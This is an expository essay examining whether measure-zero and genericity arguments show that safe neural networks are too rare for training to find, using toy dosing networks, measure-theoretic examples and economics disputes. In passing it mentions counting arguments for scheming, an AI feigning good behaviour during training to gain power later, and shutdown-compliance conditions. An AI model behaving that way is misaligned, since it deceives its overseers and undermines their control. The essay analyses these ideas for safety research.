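# What genericity and measure-zero arguments can and cannot show about the safety of trained networks

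## What is the argument that safe networks are too rare to find?

In AI safety, a genericity argument says that training will fail to produce a safe neural network because safe networks are so rare among all possible ones. Mathematicians call a property generic when it holds everywhere outside a set small enough to ignore. If being unsafe is generic, the argument goes, then a training process with no special way of finding safe networks will not find one.

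### Weights, behaviour and training

A neural network is a function with adjustable numbers, called weights, that determine which output it returns for each input. It passes the input, such as an image or a stretch of text, through layers of multiplication and addition to produce the output. Large language models have many billions of weights. A network's n weights, listed in order, give one point in the space Rⁿ, much as two coordinates give a point on a map. *A Survey of Weight Space Learning* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2026) defines weight space as the set of all possible weight values. It is typically a real vector space (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025, *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*), so distance and volume have their ordinary meaning there.

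Suppose a network with two weights, w and b, turns a sensor reading x between 0 and 1 into a dose f(x) = wx + b, where 1 is the largest dose a patient can tolerate. Call the network safe if f(x) ≤ 1 for every x in [0, 1]. A straight line is highest at one end of the interval, so the network is safe exactly when f(0) = b ≤ 1 and f(1) = w + b ≤ 1. In the plane of all pairs (w, b), these inequalities define a wedge with its corner at w = 0, b = 1. This wedge is the safe set. In general, a safety property is a condition on a network's behaviour, and its safe set contains every weight setting whose network meets that condition.

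In this example each point of the plane gives a different line, so weights and behaviour match one to one. In larger networks, different weights can give the same behaviour. If w is split into two layers, so that f(x) = vux + b, then u = 2, v = 3 and u = 6, v = 1 both give the line 6x + b, as does any other pair whose product is 6. Zhao and colleagues work through more realistic cases. Swapping two hidden units (the elements in a network's middle layers) together with their connections leaves the output the same on every input. So does doubling the weights leading into a ReLU unit, which passes positive numbers on and turns negative ones into zero, while halving the weights leading out of it. Weight space therefore divides into classes, one for each function, and these classes need not be equal in size.

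Training begins with a random draw, called random initialization. Engineers usually take the starting weights from a uniform or a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution, as Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, note. After that comes gradient descent. A loss function L gives every weight setting θ a number for how badly the network does on the training data, and the gradient ∇L(θ) points in the direction in which that number rises fastest. Each step moves the weights the other way:

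θ_new = θ − η∇L(θ)

Here η, the learning rate, is a small positive number that scales the step. The computer repeats the step many times. It usually estimates the gradient from a random batch of the data, which is why the method is called stochastic gradient descent (SGD).

Suppose the dosing network has two training examples, output 0 at x = 0 and output 2 at x = 1, and the loss is L = ½b² + ½(w + b − 2)². The gradient is w + b − 2 in the w direction and w + 2b − 2 in the b direction. Starting from (0, 0) with η = ½, gradient descent moves to (1, 1) and then to (1, ½). Later steps converge to (2, 0), the line 2x, which fits both examples exactly. The starting network was safe, but the trained network is unsafe because f(1) = 2.

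### The three steps

With these terms in place, the argument is short.

1. Rarity: the safe set is negligible in weight space.
2. Typicality: trained weights are typical of weight space, so whatever holds for nearly all weight settings holds for them too.
3. Therefore training misses the safe set.

"Negligible" has more than one mathematical meaning, but here it usually means measure zero. A set has measure zero, or is a null set, if boxes of arbitrarily small total volume can cover it, as they can cover a line in the plane. The strong form of the rarity premise is that the safe set has measure zero. If so, a uniform or Gaussian draw lands in the safe set with probability zero, and the probability is still zero after a billion draws. The weak form is that the safe set takes up a small positive fraction p of weight space. N independent draws then include at least one safe network with probability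 1 − (1 − p)^N, which rises with N, and even a slight bias towards safe weights can raise it considerably.

The fraction of networks that are safe is also defined only relative to a distribution over w and b. If w and b are uniform between −1 and 1, 87.5 per cent of the dosing networks are safe. If they are uniform between −10 and 10, 42.5 per cent are. Neither figure is negligible, so the rarity premise is false for this network and this property.

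*The Alignment Trap* (Yao, 2025) is the clearest example of the strong form. It states a theorem that the safe weights of a ReLU network have measure zero and a companion theorem that a generic training path never reaches them. In the paper's supporting simulation, 186 of 50,000 randomly sampled linear policies (simple rules for choosing an output), or 0.372 per cent, fell below a hazard threshold of 0.01. If the safe set had measure zero, the sample would have contained none, with probability one. So for the policies it covers, the simulation supports the weak form and counts against the strong one. Random sampling found a safe policy about once in 270 draws, which is often enough for a search to be practical.

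Others apply the same three steps to a different space. Yao (2025), in *On the Mathematical Impossibility of Safe Universal Approximators*, uses function space, where each point is a complete input-output behaviour. Yao describes the safe functions in this space as an "infinitesimally small island" and concludes that a randomly chosen network, if large enough, is almost surely unsafe. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares use the space of goals. In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, part of the online material for their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they call caring about people in the right way "a small, narrow target", though they do not think it impossible to hit. Counting arguments for scheming, the possibility that an AI feigns good behaviour in training to gain power later, are also of this kind.

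How rare safe networks are depends on whether we count functions or weights. There are 2^(2^m) yes-or-no functions of m binary inputs. If only one of them is safe, say the one that always answers 0, then the safe fraction is 1 in 2^(2^m), as Yao calculates. For m = 7 that is one in about 3 × 10³⁸. But this is a share of functions, and training starts from a draw of weights. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam’s razor*, sampled the weights of a ten-layer network with seven binary inputs a hundred million times for each of several initial distributions. Simple functions came up far more often than they would in a uniform draw over functions. Even for the distribution with the weakest bias towards simplicity, the paper estimates that the simplest functions are about 10²⁵ times as likely as the average one.

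A function that always answers 0 is about as simple as a function can be, so its share of weight space is about 25 orders of magnitude larger than its share of function space, even in the setting least favourable to it. This does not show that safe behaviour is common, because a safety property that only complicated functions satisfy would have a smaller share of weight space than a count of functions suggests. Goals are further removed from weights than functions are. Two networks can have the same goal and quite different weights, so the proportion of goals that are good for people does not determine the proportion of weight settings that are.

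### How the premises come apart

*IABIED Book Review*, an online assessment of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, lists two separate beliefs behind the book's pessimism: that the target is small and that current training methods are imprecise. Each belief needs its own support, because either could be true while the other is false.

Typicality can be true when rarity is false. If we draw w and b uniformly between −1 and 1 and run gradient descent for zero steps, the "trained" weights are as typical as weights can be, and the network is safe with probability 7/8.

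In the reverse example, the starting square is the same, but the property is tighter and requires f(x) to stay within 0.01 of ½x for every x in [0, 1]. The new safe set has area 0.0004, one ten-thousandth of the square, so the weak form of rarity is true. The network trains on two examples, output 0 at x = 0 and output ½ at x = 1, with the same kind of loss as before and η = ½. From every starting point in the square, the weights are inside the safe set within thirty steps. Gradient descent succeeds every time because the loss is lowest in the safe set, whereas a random draw would succeed about once in ten thousand tries.

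The conclusion can also be true when both premises are false. With the original dose limit of 1 and the examples that fit the line 2x, most starting networks are safe, but gradient descent moves every one of them towards (2, 0), which is unsafe. The danger in this case comes from the data. Refuting the rarity argument is therefore no evidence that training is safe.

The literal typicality premise fits poorly at a realistic scale. Scherlis and Belrose estimated a probability of about one in 10^360,000,000 that a draw from the initial distribution of Pythia 31M, a small language model, would behave almost exactly like the trained model. They required a divergence of at most 0.01 nats between the two models' predicted probabilities. Their method tends to underestimate the probability, but an error of millions of orders of magnitude would not change the conclusion that training reached a region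 random sampling would never have found. Replacing "is safe" with "predicts text as well as Pythia does" in the three steps would wrongly imply that nobody could have trained Pythia.

A defender of the argument can make the narrower claim that trained weights are typical only of the weight settings that fit the training data about equally well. Scherlis and Belrose discuss a family of such views under the name "volume hypothesis". On these views, apart from the loss itself, the relative volumes of different regions are the main thing that determines which networks gradient descent produces. They think the strongest version, on which training samples exactly as Bayesian inference would, is probably false for real networks, but they find weaker versions reasonable. With this narrower claim, the argument needs safe weights to be rare among the weights that fit the data. That requires its own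 evidence, because rarity in the whole space doesn't establish it.

The dosing network illustrates this too. Suppose the only training example is output ½ at x = 1, with loss ½(w + b − ½)². Every point on the line w + b = ½ fits it perfectly, but such a point is safe only if b ≤ 1, so fitting the data doesn't determine whether the network is safe. Both components of the gradient equal w + b − ½, so w and b always change by the same amount and their difference stays fixed. Training therefore moves each starting point diagonally to the line. The network ends up unsafe if b exceeded w by more than 1.5 at the start, as it does in one thirty-second of the square. Before training, one-eighth of the networks were unsafe, and neither fraction can be derived from the other without working through how training changes w and b.

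Mingard and colleagues found something comparable when they trained their ten-layer network on 64 of the 128 possible inputs until it made no errors on them, using a thousand random starts for each of three target functions. When the initial weights had a small spread, the function the network most often reached was typically simpler than the target. With the same architecture, data and optimizer but a spread eight times as large, it typically reached functions more complex than the target.

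Typicality is a claim about a training procedure, including the distribution of initial weights, the data, the loss, the learning rate and the number of steps. Establishing it for one procedure does not establish it for another. For example, fine-tuning on human ratings starts from trained weights and uses a new loss, so even a good argument for typicality in a language model's pretraining would have to be made again for fine-tuning.

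## How do measure, category and prevalence define a negligible set?

Measure, category and prevalence are three standard ways to define exactly when a set is small enough to ignore. The strong form of the rarity premise uses measure. Category comes from topology and depends only on which points lie near which others, while prevalence extends the idea of measure zero to spaces of functions. The three obey nearly the same rules, but a set can be negligible in one sense while its complement is negligible in another. Anyone who calls unsafe networks generic therefore has to say which sense they mean.

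### Three definitions

A set is null if a list of boxes, possibly infinite, can cover it with arbitrarily small total volume. The fractions are null in the number line, although every interval contains some of them. They are countable, so we can write them in a list. For any ε > 0, we can cover the first fraction with an interval of length ε/2, the second with one of length ε/4, the third with one of length ε/8 and so on. The lengths add up to ε.

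Category, which René Baire introduced in 1899, defines negligible sets without using volume. A set is nowhere dense if every ball, however small, contains a smaller ball that misses the set. The negligible sets are the meager ones, which are countable unions of nowhere dense sets. The complement of a meager set is called residual. The fractions are a countable union of single points, each nowhere dense in the line, so they are meager as well as null. By Baire's category theorem, a residual set in Rⁿ, or in any other complete metric space (roughly, one with no missing limit points), is dense, meaning it has points in every ball.

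Shyness applies to vector spaces of any dimension, including spaces of functions. Hunt, Sauer and Yorke (1992), in *Prevalence*, define it using translates, where the translate S + v is the set S shifted by the vector v. A Borel set S, meaning one built from open sets by countable set operations, is shy if some measure μ assigns zero to S and to every translate of S, and a positive, finite value to at least one compact set. (A compact set is a closed set that finitely many balls of any chosen radius can cover.) Any other set is shy if it lies inside a shy Borel set. A prevalent set is the complement of a shy one. In an addendum, Hunt and colleagues credited J. P. R. Christensen with defining the same sets in 1972 under the name "Haar zero sets", at least for separable spaces (those with a countable dense subset).

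Null, meager and shy sets follow the same four rules. Every subset and every translate of a negligible set is negligible, and so is every countable union of negligible sets. A negligible set also has no interior, meaning it contains no ball. A null set contains no ball because a ball has positive volume. A meager set contains none because, by Baire's theorem, its complement has points in every ball. For shy sets, take any measure μ that might serve in the definition and choose a compact piece of positive μ-measure that is smaller than the ball. Some translate of the ball covers that piece and so has positive measure.

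By the last rule, a nonempty open set is not negligible in any of the three senses. The safe set of the dosing network contains the open wedge b < 1, w + b < 1, so it is not negligible. In any weight space, the safe set is not negligible if it contains at least one network that stays safe under every sufficiently small change to its weights.

The union rule covers only countable unions. Each individual weight setting is a null set, but weight space is an uncountable union of them, so the rule does not apply. A Gaussian draw has probability zero of producing any particular safe network, but this does not imply anything about the probability of producing some safe network.

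### Why function space has no volume

In Rⁿ, moving a set leaves its volume unchanged. An infinite-dimensional space has no comparable notion of volume, because infinitely many disjoint balls of equal size fit inside a larger ball.

The clearest case is the space of infinite sequences (a₁, a₂, a₃, …) whose squared terms have a finite sum, with distance given by Pythagoras's theorem. This space has one axis for each position in the sequence. Suppose each axis has a point marked at distance ½ from the origin. Any two of these points are √(¼ + ¼), or about 0.71, apart, so balls of radius ¼ around them do not overlap. These balls all lie inside the ball of radius 1 around the origin, and there are infinitely many of them because there are infinitely many axes.

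Suppose a translation-invariant measure gives the large ball a finite amount. The small balls are translates of each other, so they have equal measure, and infinitely many equal amounts have a finite sum only if each is zero. Countably many balls of radius ¼ cover the whole space, so the whole space has measure zero too. Hunt and colleagues give this argument for every separable infinite-dimensional Banach space, including the space of continuous functions on [0, 1]. On such a space, every translation-invariant measure is either zero everywhere or infinite on every nonempty open set.

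In Rⁿ the argument fails because only finitely many of the small balls fit inside the large one. Each small ball has 4⁻ⁿ of the large ball's volume. For n = 1,000 that share is about 10⁻⁶⁰², but it only has to be positive for the measure to be consistent.

A weaker requirement is that null sets stay null when they are shifted. Gaussian measures on Rⁿ meet this requirement. In the infinite-dimensional spaces considered here, the only measures that meet it are the zero measure and others too large to be useful. For example, Wiener measure, which describes the random path of a diffusing particle, is a probability measure on continuous functions, but shifting a set can change its probability from zero to a positive number.

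Hunt and colleagues therefore let the measure vary with the set S. They usually use ordinary length, area or volume on a finite-dimensional subspace, which they call a probe. With a one-dimensional probe, S is shy if there is a function g such that, for every function f, the numbers λ for which f + λg belongs to S form a null set.

The continuous dosing rules on [0, 1] whose highest dose is exactly 1 form a shy set. With g equal to 1 everywhere, adding λg to a rule f moves its graph up by λ, so the highest dose is 1 for exactly one value of λ. The rules that never exceed 1 are not a shy set, because they include every function within ½ of the constant 0. The rules that exceed 1 somewhere are not a shy set either, because they include every function within ½ of the constant 2. So neither safety nor its absence is generic among continuous dosing rules, just as in the two-weight network.

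Finding a probe can take ingenuity. Almost every continuous function on [0, 1], in the sense of prevalence, has no derivative at any point, but no probe spanned by a single function g can prove this. For any continuous g, let f(x) = −x·g(x). Then f + λg equals (λ − x)·g(x), which has a derivative at x = λ for every λ between 0 and 1. The proof that Hunt and colleagues cite uses a two-dimensional probe.

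In Rⁿ, the prevalence definition of a negligible set is equivalent to measure zero. If a probability measure μ gives zero to every translate of S, then the integral of μ(S − y) over all y in Rⁿ is zero. Reversing the order of integration shows that this integral equals the volume of S, so S is null. Conversely, if S is null then so are its translates, and the uniform distribution on a ball can serve as μ. Stinchcombe (2002), in *Some Genericity Analyses in Nonparametric Statistics*, adds a third equivalent condition, that a non-degenerate Gaussian distribution gives S probability zero.

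A weight space has finite dimension, even when the dimension is in the billions. In finite dimensions, "shy" means the same as "null", so restating a claim about weights in terms of prevalence adds nothing. Prevalence is useful only when the points of the space are functions, probability distributions or other objects that no finite list of numbers can specify.

### Where measure and category disagree

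A fat Cantor set is meager but has length ½. The construction starts with the interval [0, 1] and removes an open interval of length ¼ from its middle. It then removes an open interval of length 1/16 from the middle of each of the two remaining pieces, then one of length 1/64 from the middle of each of the four pieces left, and so on forever. Step k removes 2ᵏ⁻¹ intervals of length 4⁻ᵏ, so the total removed is ¼ + ⅛ + 1/16 + … = ½. The remaining set is closed and has length ½. After k steps every remaining piece is shorter than 2⁻ᵏ, so the final set contains no interval. Because it is also closed, it is nowhere dense and therefore meager.

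If a network had one weight and its safe set were this fat Cantor set, being unsafe would be generic in the sense of category, yet a weight drawn uniformly from [0, 1] would be safe with probability 1/2. The category claim would still show that safety is fragile, because every safe weight would have unsafe weights arbitrarily close to it. But the rarity premise is about how often safety occurs, which the category claim does not establish.

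The Liouville numbers, by contrast, are residual but null. A number x is a Liouville number if, for every n and every c > 0, some fraction p/q lies within c/qⁿ of x. For fixed n and c, the numbers that meet this condition form a union of open intervals, one around every fraction, so the union is open and dense. The Liouville numbers are the intersection of countably many such unions, so they are residual.

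The case n = 3 shows that the Liouville numbers are null. For any positive c < 1, each fraction with denominator q has an interval of length 2c/q³ around it, and at most q + 1 of these fractions lie between 0 and 1. The lengths of their intervals, summed over all q, total less than 6c. Every Liouville number in [0, 1] lies in one of these intervals however small c is, so the Liouville numbers in [0, 1] have measure zero.

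The number line is thus the union of the Liouville numbers, which form a null set, and all other numbers, which form a meager set. Any weight space can be split the same way. Stinchcombe lists the points of Rᵏ with rational coordinates and puts a ball of radius ε/2ⁿ around the nth point. The union of the balls is open and dense, but its volume shrinks to zero with ε. Intersecting these unions over smaller and smaller ε gives a residual null set. If the safe weights were this set, safety would be generic by category, yet random initialization would produce it with probability zero, and if they were the complement, both conclusions would be reversed.

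The same disagreement between measure and category arises in a more familiar case, the digits of decimals. For almost every number between 0 and 1, in the sense of measure, each digit turns up one-tenth of the time in the long run. This follows from the law of large numbers, because the digits of a uniformly drawn number behave like independent rolls of a ten-sided die. But for a residual set of numbers, these long-run frequencies do not exist.

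Whatever the first k digits are, appending enough 7s raises the share of 7s above 90 per cent, and then appending enough 0s lowers it below 10 per cent. So for every N, the numbers whose share of 7s exceeds 90 per cent at some point after the Nth digit include an open dense set, and so do those whose share drops below 10 per cent. Intersecting all these sets gives a residual set on which the share of 7s rises above 90 per cent and falls below 10 per cent infinitely often. For category, it is enough that the long run of 7s is always possible, however improbable. If the first ten digits contain no 7, the quickest way past 90 per cent is 91 sevens in a row, which has probability 10⁻⁹¹.

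Vladimir Arnold's circle maps, which nobody designed as a counterexample, show how an open dense set can be improbable. Each map sends a point x on a circle to x + ω + ε sin x, where angles that differ by 2π count as the same. It turns the circle by a fixed angle ω and adds a small distortion of size ε. For some values of ω there is a stable periodic orbit, a cycle of points that attracts nearby points when the map is applied repeatedly. Hunt and colleagues report that for every ε between 0 and 1, these values of ω form an open dense set whose total length tends to zero as ε does. One interval in this set comes from fixed points, which require ω + ε sin x = 0 and so exist only if ω is within ε of 0. For ε = 0.1, that interval has length 0.2 out of 2π, or about 3 per cent of the possible angles.

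Arnold's set is open, so it is not negligible in any of the three senses, but for small ε a randomly chosen point is still unlikely to lie in it. Likewise, showing that a safe set is not negligible does not show how probable it is.

Hunt and colleagues give another example where category and measure disagree, this time about the long-run behaviour of a process that repeatedly applies the map z → eᶻ to a point in the complex plane. For a residual set of starting points, the path comes arbitrarily close to every point in the plane. For almost every starting point in the sense of measure, the path keeps returning only to the neighbourhoods of 0, 1, e, eᵉ and so on. Someone who wants to predict the path from a random start needs the second result.

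Category can be used to prove that something exists. Stefan Banach proved that there are continuous functions with no derivative at any point by showing that they form a residual set, which cannot be empty in a complete space. But in the rarity argument, the step from "the safe set is negligible" to "a random draw will miss it" is valid only if "negligible" means null. Even if the safe weights were proven to be meager, the probability of safety could be anything from zero to one.

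### Prevalence without probability

In Rⁿ, a null set has probability zero under every distribution with a density, so a measure-zero result about weights bears on random initialization. A shy set of functions need not have probability zero under a given distribution. Stinchcombe, who had written about the gap between probability and prevalence in 2001, points out that every probability measure on these infinite-dimensional spaces gives probability one to some shy set. This limits the sense in which prevalence can describe generic behaviour "in a probabilistic way", the use Ott and Yorke (2005) recommend in *Prevalence*, a survey of the theory.

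His argument starts with any probability measure P on a complete separable space. Such a measure is tight, meaning that for every ε > 0, some compact set has probability greater than 1 − ε. We can therefore choose compact sets K₁, K₂, K₃, … with probabilities above 0, ½, ⅔ and so on, and their union has probability one. In an infinite-dimensional space every compact set is shy, and a countable union of shy sets is shy. So the union is shy, and its complement is prevalent but has probability zero.

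Hunt and colleagues use category to prove that every compact set in an infinite-dimensional space is shy. For a compact set K, the vectors of the form α(x − y), where x and y are points of K and α is a number, make up a countable union of compact sets. A compact set in infinitely many dimensions has no interior, so the union is meager and some vector v lies outside it. Any line in the direction of v meets K at most once, because two meeting points would differ by a multiple of v, which would put v in the union. K and all its translates therefore have zero length along any such line, so K is shy.

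In the dosing network, drawing w and b uniformly between −1 and 1 gives a probability distribution over functions wx + b. These are all straight lines, and straight lines are shy among continuous functions because, for any continuous f, f(x) + λx² is a straight line for at most one λ. So the safe networks form a shy set of functions even though they fill 87.5 per cent of the square of weights, and the unsafe networks form a shy set too. A proof that the safe functions are shy leaves open whether all the functions the network can compute are shy as well.

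Random sampling does not avoid the problem. Suppose we draw functions independently from P to find one close to a target function x, shrinking the tolerance r and increasing the number of draws as the search goes on. Stinchcombe calls x "lonely" if, with probability one, from some stage onwards none of the draws so far is within the current tolerance of x. He showed in 2001 that a prevalent set of points is lonely, however slowly the tolerance shrinks and however fast the number of draws grows. For example, a search that makes 10ⁿ draws by stage n with a tolerance of 1/log n still misses nearly every target in this sense.

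Being non-shy is also a weaker property than having positive probability. A probability measure can give positive probability to at most countably many disjoint sets. According to *Examples of non-shy sets*, many infinite-dimensional settings contain uncountably many disjoint, non-shy Borel sets. Any probability measure therefore gives probability zero to all but countably many of them.

Stinchcombe warns that a set can come out small because the space around it is "too large". Suppose a statistical method works only when a population's mean equals its standard deviation. Among all pairs of positive numbers, the equal pairs are null, so the method generically fails. But if the population comes from a counting process in which the two must be equal, the method always works. The two-weight network is another example, since its safe set is most of a square in weight space but a shy set in function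 space.

### A dispute about auctions

*Genericity with Infinitely Many Parameters* (Anderson and Zame, 2001) describes how economists use genericity. When a desirable property fails in a few "knife-edge" situations, they show that it holds in typical ones. Since 2006 economists have disagreed over whether one such property is typical, and much of the disagreement comes from how they define "typical".

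The property concerns a seller with one object and several bidders, each of whom privately knows what the object is worth to them. The full surplus is the highest of these values. The winning bidder normally keeps part of it because the seller does not know how much that bidder would pay. Jacques Crémer and Richard McLean showed in the 1980s that a seller can typically take all of it. When the bidders' values are related, a bidder's beliefs about the others can reveal the bidder's own value, and the seller can exploit this by making payments depend on what the others report.

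Here "typically" refers to the prior, the probability distribution over the bidders' values and beliefs. Crémer and McLean assumed a fixed, finite number of types for each bidder, where a type is a value together with a belief about the other bidders. Heifetz and Neeman did not fix the number of types and reached the opposite conclusion in *On the Generic (Im)Possibility of Full Surplus Extraction in Mechanism Design* (2006).

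The seller can extract the full surplus only if, with probability one, a bidder's beliefs determine the bidder's value. Suppose two types of the same bidder have identical beliefs about everyone else, but one values the object at 5 and the other at 8. The second type can pretend to be the first. Because its beliefs are the same, it expects to win as often and pay as much as the first type would, and it gains 3 more than the first type each time it wins. To stop it from pretending, the seller has to leave it some of the surplus.

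Next they mix priors. Let f be a prior that meets the condition and g one that does not, and suppose a biased coin determines which of them describes the bidders. Unless the coin always picks f, the types that make g fail the condition have positive probability, so the mixture fails it too. So f is the only prior on the line from g to f that can allow full extraction. Using this line as a probe, they show that the set of priors with full extraction is shy.

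The original definition of shyness has to be modified for sets of probability distributions. Probability distributions form a convex set, so a mixture of two of them is again a distribution. That convex set is shy within the larger vector space of signed measures, so under the original definition every set of distributions would be shy. Anderson and Zame had solved this by requiring the test measure to lie inside the convex set, and Heifetz and Neeman use their version.

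Crémer and McLean's space of priors is not convex. Mixing two priors that each have two types per bidder can give a prior with four, which lies outside the space, so the probe leaves the space too. Barelli (2009), in *On the genericity of full surplus extraction in mechanism design*, points out that the two results are therefore not comparable. Chen and Xiong (2013), in *Genericity and Robustness of Full Surplus Extraction*, then also dropped the fixed number of types. They worked with priors on the universal type space, which can represent every possible hierarchy of beliefs and which Heifetz and Neeman had also covered. They found that full extraction is topologically generic.

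Chen and Xiong's proof relies on robustness instead of mixtures. A lemma in their supplement states that, under a mechanism like Crémer and McLean's, a bidder's expected gain varies continuously with the bidder's type, and that certain sets of priors are open. A category argument needs open sets because the intersection of countably many open dense sets is residual. Gizatulina and Hellwig (2017) later found that full extraction is also generically possible in more general type spaces, using a proof similar to that of a classical theorem about continuous functions.

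The results of Heifetz and Neeman and of Chen and Xiong can both be right, because a set of distributions can be shy and residual at once. For a simpler example, fix a number z and consider the probability distributions on the line that give z positive probability. Mixing even the slightest chance of z into any other distribution gives it this property, so by the mixing test almost every distribution has the property, which makes it prevalent. But for each k, the distributions that give z a probability of at least 1/k form a closed set. This set has no interior, because moving the probability at z a tiny distance away barely changes a distribution but takes it out of the set. All these sets together are therefore meager, so the distributions that give z zero probability are both shy and residual.

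Similarly, in the auctions, mixing in a little of a prior that prevents full extraction makes it fail, but a small perturbation can restore it by giving different beliefs to two types that had the same ones. Heifetz and Neeman note that the priors where beliefs determine values and the priors where they do not are both dense in the universal type space.

They also use the example of the number z to show that prevalence has no counterpart of Fubini's theorem, which lets one compute a volume slice by slice. Any one distribution gives positive probability to only countably many numbers z, yet for any fixed z, almost every distribution gives z positive probability. This cannot happen with measure zero in finite dimensions. They describe the set of distributions that give z positive probability as large in the sense of category, but this looks like a slip, because the condition they check is that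 every interval around z has positive probability. The uniform distribution on [0, 1] meets that condition at z = ½ but gives ½ itself probability zero.

A seller cannot infer from any of this how likely full extraction is. By Stinchcombe's argument, a distribution over priors could put all its probability on a shy set, and a residual set can have probability zero. Heifetz and Neeman also conjecture, without a proof, that for every small ε neither the priors that let a seller extract at least a share 1 − ε of the surplus nor the remaining priors are shy. If they are right, prevalence can classify full extraction as generic or negligible, but not extraction of at least 99 per cent.

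### Fairness for almost every population

In *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences*, Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues (2022) apply prevalence to a problem in machine learning. Their running example is a college that can admit at most a share b of its applicants. A policy gives each applicant a probability of admission based on test score and race. All the decision makers want to admit students who will graduate, and they differ only in how much weight they put on diversity. A policy is strongly Pareto dominated if there is another policy within the admissions limit that all of them prefer.

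One of the paper's fairness conditions, counterfactual equalized odds, requires the admission rate to be the same for every race group among applicants who would graduate if admitted, and likewise among those who would not. The theorem is that for almost every joint distribution of applicants' characteristics and potential outcomes, every policy that meets this condition is strongly Pareto dominated. It assumes that the expected value of admitting an applicant varies smoothly enough across the population to have a density. Similar results hold for two other families of conditions, including one that forbids race from influencing decisions along chosen causal paths. Counterfactual predictive parity, which requires only that the same share of rejected applicants in each group would have graduated, is an exception because an undominated policy can satisfy it, though the paper rules this out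 in some common cases.

The proof first shows that, for a given population, at most one fair policy could be undominated. An undominated policy must admit the applicants in each group whose expected value is above a cut-off and reject those below. Requiring equal admission rates across groups for applicants who would graduate ties one group's cut-off to the other's, and the budget then fixes both. The next step is to alter the population slightly by moving some applicants who would not graduate from one side of a cut-off to the other. Almost every such alteration makes the admission rates for these applicants unequal across groups, so the remaining candidate is no longer fair. Prevalence extends this result from small alterations to the whole space of populations.

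The theorem is about almost every population. If characteristics and outcomes can take only m combinations, a population is a list of m probabilities that add up to one, and "almost every" has its ordinary meaning of all but a null set of such lists. If there are infinitely many combinations, "almost every" is defined by prevalence. Stinchcombe's gap then applies, and the theorem does not guarantee that domination has probability one under every distribution over populations.

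The theorem does not involve a network's weights. If we trained a thousand admissions models on one fixed population, it would not help us work out how many were fair. It also does not imply that fair policies are hard to find. Admitting everyone with the same probability b satisfies counterfactual equalized odds in every population. Nilforoshan and colleagues also prove that, given the relevant statistics about the applicants, linear programming can efficiently compute the best policy that meets each of their fairness conditions, whenever one exists.

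## Which safety properties could have measure zero?

The form of a safety property mostly determines whether its safe set can have measure zero. The safe set usually has positive volume if the property allows some error, as "the dose stays below 1" does, and measure zero if it requires exact equality, as "the dose is 1" does. Properties that cover infinitely many inputs can have safe sets of either kind.

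### Why a margin gives positive volume

Consider a language model that reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and at most 1,000 tokens per prompt, there are about 10^4,699 possible prompts, an enormous number but a finite one. Suppose we fix a list of hazardous replies of limited length and call the model safe if, on every prompt, the probability of a hazardous reply is below 0.001. For each prompt x, define the margin

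m_x(θ) = 0.001 − (probability of a hazardous reply to x at weights θ).

The model is safe exactly when all these margins are positive.

The computation from weights to probabilities consists of addition, multiplication and other continuous operations, so each margin changes continuously with θ. If θ is safe, its smallest margin m is positive because there are finitely many prompts. By continuity, each prompt x has a positive distance r_x such that moving the weights by less than r_x changes that prompt's margin by less than m. The smallest r_x is also positive because there are finitely many, so every network within that distance of θ is safe.

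If a safety property still holds after every sufficiently small change to the weights, the set of safe weights is open. It contains a ball around each of its points, so it has positive volume unless it is empty. Yao's theorem that safe ReLU networks have measure zero is therefore hard to reconcile with any such property.

The inputs can also form a continuous range, if it is closed and bounded. *Topological properties of the set of functions generated by neural networks* (Petersen, Raslan and Voigtlaender, 2018) proved that for standard feedforward networks on such a range, a small enough change in the weights changes the output only slightly on all inputs at once. If a network's output is below a limit everywhere on the range, its highest output is also below the limit, and the gap between the two is a margin.

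Whether a safety requirement is open can depend on how the network's scores become actions. Language models usually end with a softmax, which gives every token a positive probability. If we require a hazardous reply to have probability exactly zero, no weights meet the requirement, so the safe set is empty. But if the model always picks the highest-scoring token, it can avoid hazardous replies even after small changes to its weights, as long as the chosen token scores strictly higher than every other token at each step.

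The same distinction applies to the condition, proposed in *Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023), that an agent must shut down with probability 1 when told to. The paper's policies choose deterministically from finitely many options, and a network that picks its highest-scoring option can satisfy the condition on an open set of weights, even though the condition looks like an equality.

*On the Formal Limits of Alignment Verification* (Agarwal, 2026) gives each system an alignment score between 0 and 1 and requires a score of at least 1 − δ. If the score varies continuously with the weights, then for any positive δ the weights that score strictly above 1 − δ form an open set, which has positive measure if any such weights exist. When δ = 0, only systems that score exactly 1 qualify, and their weights could form a set of measure zero. The paper's impossibility theorem is about certifying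 alignment efficiently over all inputs, so it doesn't show how common aligned systems are.

A set with positive volume can still be a tiny fraction of weight space. If safety required each of a million weights to lie in the middle 90 per cent of its range, the safe fraction would be 0.9^1,000,000, or about 10^−45,757. The proof above rules out the strong form of the rarity premise for margin properties that some network satisfies, but the weak form could still be true.

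There is some evidence that real models stay safe when their weights change slightly. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) describes "safety basins", connected regions around a trained model in which the success rate of attacks stays within a threshold. To measure a basin, researchers shift the weights by random amounts in random directions and average the safety margin. If the set of safe weights had measure zero, a random shift whose distribution has a density would leave that set with probability one, and there would be no basin to measure. The paper also reports that safety collapses abruptly at the edges of basins.

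A safe network may tolerate much larger weight changes in some directions than in others. According to *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026), safety seems to depend on a small set of directions in weight space. Changes along these directions degrade safety, while changes at right angles to them should preserve it. A safe region of this shape is thin in a few directions and wide in the rest, but it still has positive volume.

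### Exact and unlimited demands on the dosing network

Let the dosing network's weights w and b now range from −2 to 2, which gives a square of area 16. The share of this square that is safe depends on what we ask of f(x) = wx + b:

| Requirement | Share of the square |
|---|---|
| f(x) ≤ 1 for all x from 0 to 1 | 62.5% |
| f(1) = 1 | 0 |
| f(1) within 0.01 of 1 | 0.375% |
| f(x) ≤ 1 for all x from −1,000 to 1,000 | 0.056% |
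| f(x) ≤ 1 for every real x | 0 |

The original requirement holds when b ≤ 1 and w + b ≤ 1. When b is between −2 and −1, every w in the square is safe, which contributes an area of 4. When b is between −1 and 1, the safe values of w run from −2 to 1 − b, which contributes 6. The safe area is therefore 10 out of 16.

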